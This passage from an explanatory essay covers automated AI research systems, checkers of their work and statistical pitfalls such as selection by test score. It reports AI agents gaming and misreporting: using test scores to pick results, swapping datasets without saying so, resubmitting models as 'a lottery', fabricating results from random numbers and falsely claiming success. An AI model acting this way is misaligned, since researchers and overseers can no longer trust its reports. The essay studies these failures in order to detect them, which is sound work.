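# Automated science systems: the errors they catch, the errors they introduce, and what this means for interpretability

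## What automated science systems do and how their errors are counted

Automated science systems are computer programs that do or check scientific research with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Robot Scientist" that, two decades ago, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them in a laboratory and interpreted the results. Most current systems run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most of them study machine learning, where experiments are programs and don't require a laboratory. Some of these systems, called AI scientist systems, propose a study, run the experiments and write the paper. Others act as checkers, which review papers, compare them with their code, or rerun the code.

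An AI scientist system can write up a false result in fluent prose, and an automated checker can miss an error or object to sound work. Whether automation leaves science with fewer errors or more depends on how often each of these mistakes happens, which a single headline figure seldom shows. The question matters especially in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because researchers there still disagree about the right units of description.

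### From idea to review

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the research workflow into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. Of the seven systems it compares, only the first version of The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, automated all four stages. Two others, Carl and Zochi, kept a human expert at three checkpoints.

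*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist works. The user names a subfield of machine learning. The language model builds an archive of research ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches a database of papers and drops any idea too close to existing work. For the experiments, it either adapts a program that a human supplied or writes its own. When it writes its own, it starts with a rough version, then moves through tuning and the main experiments to ablations (runs that remove one part of a method to see what that part contributed). Along the way, it tries many variants in a branching search and carries the best performer forward. It keeps notes on the experiments, then uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference template section by section, adding citations across 20 rounds of literature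 search. Finally, the model writes five reviews of the paper, then takes the role of the conference official who weighs them and accepts or rejects the paper.

The team sent three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one of them an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. Humans picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one in three is not the system's success rate. The team lists wrong implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

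Later systems put more checks inside the pipeline. *ScientistTwo* (2026) applies a pass-or-fail test at each step: whether the idea is novel, whether the method beats the baseline, and whether the simulated review score is high enough. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) links production and review more closely by having a reviewer from a different model family rerun the study from its records before the producing agent revises the paper. All five runs produced a revised paper whose results others could recompute on an ordinary laptop.

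Checkers also work on research that humans wrote. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language-model workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

The errors a checker can find depend first on the records the producer provides. Luo and colleagues built an automated auditor for AI-written research and measured how often it correctly told flawed runs from sound ones. It was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

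### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Researchers can read every one of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to do so.

The obvious unit to study is the single artificial neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A list of activations is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and a feature is a direction in that space that is taken to stand for one concept. The further the activations extend along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. (Barez and colleagues define the word more loosely, to allow for curved shapes as well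 as straight directions, and much turns on that difference.)

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such directions from the first network's activations. It rewrites each list of activations, h, as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , with most of the z's equal to zero.

Each d is a feature, and its z measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the total size of the z's, so the SAE learns to rebuild h using only a few features at a time. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature.

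A circuit is a set of network components thought to carry out one task together. In the textbook example, a small language model continues a repeated sequence by predicting C after A B C A B. One component copies information about each word to the next position, and a later component uses that information to find the word that followed B earlier.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component affects a model's output. They run the model on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and replace one component's activity in the first run with its activity from the second. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. Steering tests a direction in the model's activations. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes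 as predicted. For instance, adding a "refusal" direction can make a model decline requests it would otherwise answer.

### Reporting, method and framework errors

A reporting error is a statement in a paper that the code, data or logs do not support. Suppose a paper reports that patching one component changed the model's answer on 90 of 100 prompts, but the saved output shows 60. The experiment may have been sound, and anyone with the output file can check the number in a minute.

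A method error occurs when an experiment ran as described but its design or analysis does not support the conclusion. For example, a researcher might add a direction labelled "honesty" to a model's activations, see more honest answers, and conclude that the model normally uses this direction when it answers honestly. The reported numbers are correct, but the researcher never tried random directions of the same length. Even a good comparison with random directions would not establish the conclusion, because steering can affect several features at once or work through a pathway that has little to do with the model's usual computation. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines and hand-picked examples among the field's ongoing problems.

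A framework error is a flaw in the concepts used to frame a question, so even correctly run experiments mislead. Suppose a model stores the twelve months as points around a ring and works out dates by moving along it. A researcher trains an SAE, which can only return straight directions, and gets twelve features, each active on its own month. Steering along each feature works, steering along random directions has no effect, and the code reruns without errors. Yet the list of twelve features leaves out the ring, which would explain how the model calculates dates. The twelve directions could still be called a fair but clumsy description, and it is not obvious when a clumsy description becomes an error. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts do lie along curved surfaces, and they regard the idea of one direction per concept as "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

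A checker can be good at finding one of these kinds of error and still miss another. A program that compares tables with output files would catch the 90 that should be 60 but miss the problem with the honesty study. FabScore works at this level, looking for mismatches between papers and their code. A reviewer that asks for baselines might reject the honesty study but miss the error involving the months. Any system that judges interpretability research by the field's own conventions, including MechEvalAgent, runs this risk.

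Other fields show the same unevenness. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) reports an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. Rerunning the code reproduced the results of 85% of the articles, and 26 articles contained substantive coding errors. At most 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least nine of those with errors did reproduce, because rerunning faulty code gives the same wrong answer.

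Reviewers who only read a paper can miss omissions, because deleting information leaves no false sentence to object to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. Seven errors went undetected by every reviewer, and all seven were places where Litvak had deleted information.

Checkers that do run code can still misinterpret the results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment by Ahmad and colleagues in which AI agents spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing studies. Their audits recomputed headline findings from saved files and reproduced every one they tested. But of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed, a method error that recomputing would not reveal.

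### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. This rate is easily confused with the share of reported errors that are false, but the two can differ greatly because correct claims usually outnumber wrong ones.

Let π be the share of claims that are wrong (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N claims, πN are wrong, and the checker catches rπN of those. The other (1−π)N are correct, and it flags f(1−π)N of them anyway. Precision is the real catches divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

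precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1−π))

Take a hypothetical checker that examines 1,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, with 80% recall. It catches 40 of the 50 errors. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 correct claims, so only 40 of its 135 flags are real and its precision is about 30%. Cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and the false flags fall to between nine and ten, which lifts precision to about 81%. Recall is the same in both cases. The same hypothetical checker gives very different results as the base rate changes:

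| Share of claims that are wrong | Precision at a 10% false-alarm rate | Precision at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 25% | 73% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

So a checker that raises too many false alarms to be useful on papers with few errors may be well worth running on papers with many. For the same reason, precision measured on a benchmark with many planted errors will overstate a checker's precision on ordinary papers.

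Many evaluations measure only recall. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are pooled: ten independent checkers that each flag 5% of correct claims would together flag 40%. Recall also varies widely between checkers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors, in machine learning as well as astrophysics.

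The experiment that Maier describes is one of the rarer ones to measure both recall and false alarms. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts (69% recall), but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63% false alarms). If 5% of drafts were flawed, a flag from such a referee would be right about 5.5% of the time, hardly better than picking drafts at random. Sixteen drafts is a small sample, and the test was hard because the corrected versions openly discussed the old weakness.

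Terminology can mislead here as well. For the built-in reviewer of The AI Scientist, Yamada and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 52% on conference papers from 2025. "Positive" in their table means "accept", so the reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Treated as a detector of papers that deserve rejection, it had a recall of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Human reviewers in a 2021 consistency experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, come out at 83% and 52% on the same reading. The two have the same balanced accuracy, 66%, which averages performance on accepted and rejected papers and so hides the fact that the machine erred towards leniency and the humans towards severity. (Rejection is also a poor stand-in for error, since conferences turn down plenty of correct papers for being dull.)

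Error rates also depend on whether one counts articles or individual numbers. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow flagged 78% of its articles. An article that prints 150 numbers, each with an independent 1% chance of a discrepancy, would have a 78% chance of drawing at least one flag. The 78% figure could reflect many serious mistakes or many small slips.

### Catching errors against introducing them

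Judging these systems fairly requires the error rate of those that write papers, the recall and precision of those that check them, and some measure of how often anyone acts on the findings. If authors correct half of the 40 real errors caught by the hypothetical checker, the literature loses 20 errors. If an AI scientist system meanwhile adds 500 new claims and 10% of them are wrong, the literature gains 50. A lower error rate in the new claims or more corrections by authors would shrink the net increase, and could reverse it.

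The rates also depend on each other. A checker's recall on human mistakes may not carry over to the mistakes of an AI scientist system, especially when the same model is behind both. Many of the agents in Maier's account ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability, where a single language model may name every feature in a dictionary. A systematic fault in that model would affect all the names, whereas human investigators err somewhat independently.

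Evaluations measure action on the findings least, even though flagging an error in a database does not correct it. Some examples come from the agent community, where 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. In another case, an agent acting as journal editor warned of gaps between code and claims in three submissions, and within two minutes a different agent had audited its own paper, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrawn it. Without the leak, the paper's reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to a non-significant 64.6%. But negative results earned the same credit as positive ones in that community, so an agent had less to lose by withdrawing a paper than a researcher with a published article and a reputation to protect.

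## How choosing by score distorts an automated experiment

An AI scientist system runs many versions of an experiment and writes up only a few, usually the ones with the best scores. Part of any score is luck, so the top-scoring version tends to be one of the luckier ones, and the same method would score lower on fresh data. The paper accurately reports the score the program printed, so a tool like FabScore, which compares papers with their code, would find no mismatch. This is a method error, and it is hard to spot because the evidence is in the runs that the paper leaves out.

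Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems for this fault and three others: picking easy benchmarks, training on test data, and reporting only flattering metrics. A benchmark is a standard dataset for comparing methods, and a metric is the formula that turns a method's answers into a score. The systems were The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, which plans a study, runs it and writes the report, with as much or as little human feedback as the user wants. Both ran on their default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini took over the coding in The AI Scientist v2 after Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2025. These models are several generations old, so the rates below describe the systems of 2025. But some of the faults come from the design of the systems, and a better model alone would not remove them.

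### A task that no model had seen

Language models train on much of the web, so a system that tries to improve on a famous benchmark may already have seen the answers. It may also pick a dataset because the dataset is popular, and an observer could not tell whether it did so for that reason or because the dataset is easy. Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI scientist system has to design a program that learns the rule from labelled examples and then classifies new rows.

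Because the team wrote the rules, it could set the difficulty of each dataset and corrupt the labels by known amounts. Each dataset had the usual three parts: a training set that the program learns from, a validation set on which the researcher compares versions of the program, and a test set that the researcher uses only at the end, to get the score for the paper.

### Which benchmarks and metrics the systems chose

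For the benchmark test, the team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The list showed a supposed best previous score for each dataset, with higher scores for the easier ones. The system had to choose four datasets. If it chose them to make its own method look good, it should have tended to pick the easier ones.

Agent Laboratory mostly chose datasets by their position on the list. It made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets. Four random picks would match the first four about once in 4,845 tries. When the team removed the previous best scores, the figure was still 79.6%. Because the list was in random order, choosing this way favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. Outside the experiment, however, lists are seldom in random order, so whoever writes the list would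 in effect choose the benchmarks.

The AI Scientist v2 did choose the easiest datasets more often when it was shown the previous best scores. It generated 1,000 research ideas without the scores and 1,000 with them, and about a third of the ideas in each batch named their datasets. Without the scores, those choices were spread roughly evenly over five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest level. With the scores, 47.1% were at the easiest level.

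This may not count as cherry-picking. Accuracy is high on an easy dataset, but so is the score to beat, which leaves a new method less room to improve on it. The AI Scientist v2 also chose the datasets before running any experiment, so it could not have picked the ones on which its method had done well. Even so, the resulting paper would report results on mostly easy data, and a reader would not know that harder data had been available.

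The metric test needed two formulas that were equally reasonable and could be made to disagree. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight C, the number of different shapes in it, so that getting a varied row right counts for more:

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of C over the rows classified correctly) / (sum of C over all rows)

Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The team then flipped the labels of 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more than the colour-weighted one, or did the equivalent with colours. After the colour corruption, a simple baseline program scored 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour, so reporting only the higher score would have made the result look five points better.

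Agent Laboratory again followed the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape metric first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse-looking result. When they listed the colour metric first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, and all three were among the ten runs where that metric gave the better-looking result. Three runs in ten against none in ten is weak evidence of choosing by score (p = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test), and Luo and colleagues concluded that they had found no deliberate misuse. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape metric in two. In the other 16 it used measures of its own instead, such as training loss.

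### A ceiling that honest runs cannot pass

To find out whether the systems trained on test data, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly will not match the flipped labels, so its test accuracy cannot rise much above 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit means something has gone wrong, possibly that the program was trained on the test labels.

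Neither system did this in any of its 20 runs. Agent Laboratory often scored far below the ceiling, with seven runs under 55% on a task where random guessing gives 50%. One of its runs scored 71.0%, above the ceiling of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling in five runs, three of them at 100%.

The generated code showed that the systems got these scores by testing their programs on a small part of the data, or on a new dataset they had made up, which presumably lacked the flipped labels. The reason stated in Agent Laboratory's logs was speed. Its papers did not mention the substitution, and neither did some papers from The AI Scientist v2. This is a reporting error, because the paper describes a different dataset from the one the code used.

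A ceiling test detects only large effects. One of the five suspicious runs scored 80.3% against a ceiling of 80%, a gap that chance alone could produce on 10,000 test items, and the problem was visible only in the code. Picking the luckiest of several legitimate runs would add about half a point on a test set of that size, too little for a ceiling test to detect, so the team designed another test for this effect.

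### Swapping the test scores

Both systems choose among finished experiments with what Luo and colleagues call a reward function, which looks at the plan, the code and the results of each candidate. In Agent Laboratory it gives each candidate a mark between 0 and 1. In The AI Scientist v2 it looks at the whole set and names the most promising one. The results in front of it include the test scores, which should play no part in the choice. The team checked whether they did:

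1. The system carries out a full project on clean data and logs every trial, with its training, validation and test scores.
2. The team takes five candidates from the log that rank in the same order on all three scores. Candidate 1 is best on everything and candidate 5 is worst on everything.
3. The reward function picks a winner from these five.
4. The team makes a copy of the set and reverses the test scores, leaving the training and validation scores as they were. Candidate 1 now has the worst test score and candidate 5 the best.
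5. The reward function picks again. If it relies on training and validation scores, its choices should not change.

The team did this for 20 projects per system and repeated each choice ten times, which gives 200 choices in each column:

| Candidate, ranked by training and validation score | Agent Laboratory, real test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, real test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
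|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time. It had never chosen that candidate before. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

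The reversal is an extreme case. Real candidates seldom combine an excellent validation score with a very poor test score, and a careful researcher who saw this would suspect a bug. Normally the two scores agree, so choosing by either would pick much the same winner. The experiment therefore establishes that the reward functions use the test score, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. Most of the inflation should come from cases where several candidates are about equally good and luck on the test set decides between them. In principle, withholding the test scores until the system has made its choice would fix this without a better model.

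### How much the best score exaggerates

The size of the effect in a close contest follows from basic statistics. Suppose that k candidates all have the same true accuracy p, and that each takes a test of n items. The measured accuracy of a candidate scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and for reasonably large n the scatter is close to a normal distribution. Each score is therefore roughly p + Z√(p(1−p)/n), where Z is a standard normal variable, the usual bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of the k scores belongs to the candidate with the largest Z, so on average it exceeds the truth by

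inflation ≈ E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)] × √(p(1−p)/n)

Take p = 0.7 and n = 1,000. The square root is then 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points. The expected maximum of five standard normals is 1.16 and that of twenty is 1.87. The inflation comes to about 1.7 points with five candidates and 2.7 points with twenty. In the second case the paper would report 72.7% for a method whose true accuracy is 70%, and many machine-learning papers claim improvements no larger than that. For other sizes, again with p = 0.7:

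| Candidates | 200 test items | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 6.1 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 150 | 8.6 points | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

Adding candidates raises the inflation slowly. Enlarging the test set lowers it slowly too, since halving the inflation takes four times as many items.

In practice the figure is usually smaller, because the candidates' errors are correlated. The candidates take the same test, and variants of one method tend to fail on the same items. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, each error has a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so only the separate parts affect which candidate wins. The inflation is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ), which halves it at ρ = 0.75. It also shrinks when one candidate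 is clearly better than the rest, because that candidate will usually win without luck. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits.

The same arithmetic applies to interpretability. Suppose a researcher searches a sparse autoencoder's 10,000 features for one that distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, using 200 labelled examples, half of each kind. If none of the features is related to honesty, each will have an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so if the features are independent, the best one will look about 64% accurate. An automated agent can run this search in seconds, and if a paper showed only the winning feature, readers would not know that 9,999 others had been tested.

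### Why the auditor needs the logs

A reader with only the finished paper has almost no way to detect this kind of selection. Given only the paper, Luo and colleagues' auditor, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 47% of flawed projects and 44% of sound ones, little better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones. For selection by test score, it caught 67% of cases, up from 32%, while the false-alarm rate barely changed. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80%, because that fault is directly visible in the code.

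These results come from favourable conditions. Half of the projects contained the fault, and the auditor had instructions for finding that one fault. For leakage and misuse of metrics, which the two systems rarely or never committed, the team planted most of the errors by hand. If only one project in ten were flawed, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 22% of the projects the auditor flagged would contain the fault. An editor could use such an auditor to choose which papers to examine more closely, but not to reject papers.

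### Holding a test back

The standard protection against selection bias is to choose by one score and report another. Suppose a researcher picks the winner on test A and then scores it on test B, which played no part in the choice. The winner was probably lucky on A, but if the errors on the two tests are independent, that luck does not carry over, and the winner's score on B is right on average, however many candidates there were. This protection lasts only until someone uses B to choose between methods, because the winning score on B is then inflated too.

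Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe a project at Anthropic designed with this protection in mind. Their automated researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten unwanted behaviours out of small language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent then posted the result to a forum shared by all five and tried again.

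Several features of the set-up limited how much selection could distort the results. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and could not revise the description afterwards. A monitoring model compared the description with the code. The agents never saw the test questions, and they knew only in general terms that each behaviour had another benchmark. On all ten of these held-out benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, which made those scores unfit as a final test, so they ran two more tests. In the first, they applied the chosen method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The second was Petri, an audit in which a language model invents new scenarios, converses with the model under test and grades the worst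 behaviour that occurs. The trained models did better on almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

The team also tried optimising on a single benchmark instead of several. The gains did not generalise, as one would expect if much of the improvement on any single score comes from the peculiarities of that benchmark.

According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The agents were optimising their scores on these same benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say that the best of roughly 150 scored methods is biased upwards. The formula above gives a rough estimate of the bias. If a model improves from 50% to 70% on each of four benchmarks of 200 items, which is close to the project's average size, the best of 150 equally good and independent methods would appear to close about nine percentage points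 more of the gap than it really did. A bias of that size hardly matters for a result of 96%, but it would be about a third of a result of 26%.

The project compared the agents with 28 human researchers, each with at least a year of work in AI safety and a paper on one of the behaviours. The researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers' methods averaged 20%.

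Luck in selection cannot explain a difference that large. But the agents had around 150 attempts and could learn from each, whereas the humans submitted written ideas and never saw how they scored. There were only about four human ideas per behaviour, so the best of those four was compared with the best of around 150 agent attempts. Chen and colleagues also point out the difference in iteration and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

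Some agents deliberately exploited the role of luck in selection. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these re-runs reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

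How often agents cheat in this way varies widely between models. Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 that, on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A forum like the one at Anthropic can also spread cheating. In experiments on more than 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) found that 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

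### What a held-out test cannot catch

A held-out test corrects for luck on one set of questions, but not for a fault that both tests share. If the benchmarks for deception all miss some form of it, a method that leaves that form untouched can still pass them all. The risk is greater when the tests are similar, and for some behaviours Chen and colleagues could not find a separate dataset and had to split one benchmark in two. Petri helps because it shares no scenarios with the benchmarks. But its auditor and judge were Claude models, as were the agents that designed the methods, so all three may miss the same problems.

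A held-out test also cannot detect damage to something that nobody measures, or that somebody measures too coarsely. The project rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general ability, as judged by short tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores on instruction-following fell for all ten of the reported methods, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop on its own was within the margin of error, but if gains and losses were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten are not fully independent, since some methods started from the same model. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. A search that rewards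 safety scores and penalises only large losses of ability will tend to find methods that trade some ability for higher safety scores.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 optimised for the Petri score itself. It spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, tested over 50 solutions, and reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best of many scores on the audit that the agent was optimising for, so Petri is no longer the independent check that it was for the small models.

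### When there is no score to hold out

Everything so far assumes that a trustworthy score exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about research that lacks one. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to say how. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

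Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, contains many such tasks. For example, researchers cannot safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would. They have to rely on substitutes, including tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, and interpretability methods such as probes of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal.

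Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on selection and do not assume that the AI researchers are trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the outputs that survive are the ones human judges like. If the judges have a blind spot on a task, the surviving errors will cluster in it. Lucky test scores are selected in the same way, except that the errors there come from sampling noise instead of the judges' mistakes. A larger test set averages out sampling noise, but adding reviewers with the same blind spot does not help, and neither does using a held-out reviewer who shares it.

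They also warn that AI systems may make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so alert the model being examined that it is being tested for scheming. Solutions for very advanced systems may also rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

Another of their concerns arises even if every study is correct. A verdict on whether a model is safe combines many pieces of evidence, whose errors may be correlated because the same model produced them all or because they share an assumption. If each of m studies has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/m). With 100 studies, the typical error of the average is 0.1σ if the errors are independent but about 0.55σ if ρ = 0.3, and adding more studies would barely reduce the latter. Anyone who assumed independence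 in that case would underestimate the typical error by a factor of more than five.

Science can usually recover from undetected errors because later work exposes them. For decades, physicists believed that an ether carried light waves, until experiment and theory forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research cannot rely on this, because a mistake may not come to light until a dangerous system has been released.

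In the Anthropic project, Chen and colleagues cite this argument and offer a partial reply. They say they chose their ten behaviours because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works, and they limit their conclusions to problems that can be measured this way. Within those limits the reply is good, and the held-out tests support it. But a person still had to decide that a given benchmark measures deception, which Bowkis and colleagues would call a fuzzy task, and a language model marks the answers for some of the benchmarks. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much of alignment research can be turned into trustworthy benchmarks, and ten successes on behaviours chosen for being measurable are weak evidence about the rest.

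Bowkis and colleagues' central claim is that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, but they support it mostly by reasoning about how such systems learn. The evidence they cite on current models concerns cruder failures. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch. Comparing how often reviewers miss planted or known errors in human-written and AI-written research would test the claim more directly.

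If Bowkis and colleagues are right, rewarding AI systems for research that people approve of will not produce reliable work on the hardest questions. They see two alternatives. One is to train the systems on tasks that people can check and hope that the good behaviour carries over to tasks that people cannot check. This requires a way to predict whether it will. The other is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, as in proposals where two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of this would suffice, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

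## When the paper does not match the code

Reporting errors are the easiest kind to check, yet AI scientist systems still make many of them. In these systems, a program runs and saves its output, a model summarises that output, and another call to the model turns the summary into a paper. The paper reads just as fluently when an earlier step has failed.

Sometimes the system cannot find the dataset it planned to use, so it creates mock data, but the paper still names the real dataset. Sometimes a metric is too hard to implement, so the system enters a plausible value instead. In other cases, the experiment runs properly, but the model copies the wrong number from the log.

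*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that looks for all of these, which they ran on 144 papers by AI authors. They call every such mismatch a fabrication, whether or not anyone intended it, so the term also covers errors as minor as a wrong dataset name.

### A success rate drawn from a bell curve

One of the papers was submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with an AI as the main author. It reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA, and defined success rate as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a set number of steps. But the evaluation script drew random numbers from a bell curve centered on 0.85 instead of counting attempts. The numbers average close to 85%, and their spread looks just like the variation between repeated runs of a real experiment.

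As with other faulty code, rerunning the script would give much the same answer, so somebody has to read it.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a computer-vision paper by the coding agent Kimi Code. The code contained prewritten benchmark scores, and each run generated its "results" by drawing random numbers around those scores.

### How FabScore checks a paper

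FabScore hands the paper and its code to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files and run commands. The agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, and every figure. It skips statements without a number, such as "significant improvement", and settings such as the number of training rounds.
2. It reads the code and any saved logs without running anything. This settles some claims. To verify a figure at this stage, the agent has to find the data behind it, since a saved image proves nothing.
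3. It runs the relevant experiments for the claims that are still open.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

The 144 papers contained 6,978 claims, which came out as follows:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
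| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number does not | 3.0% |
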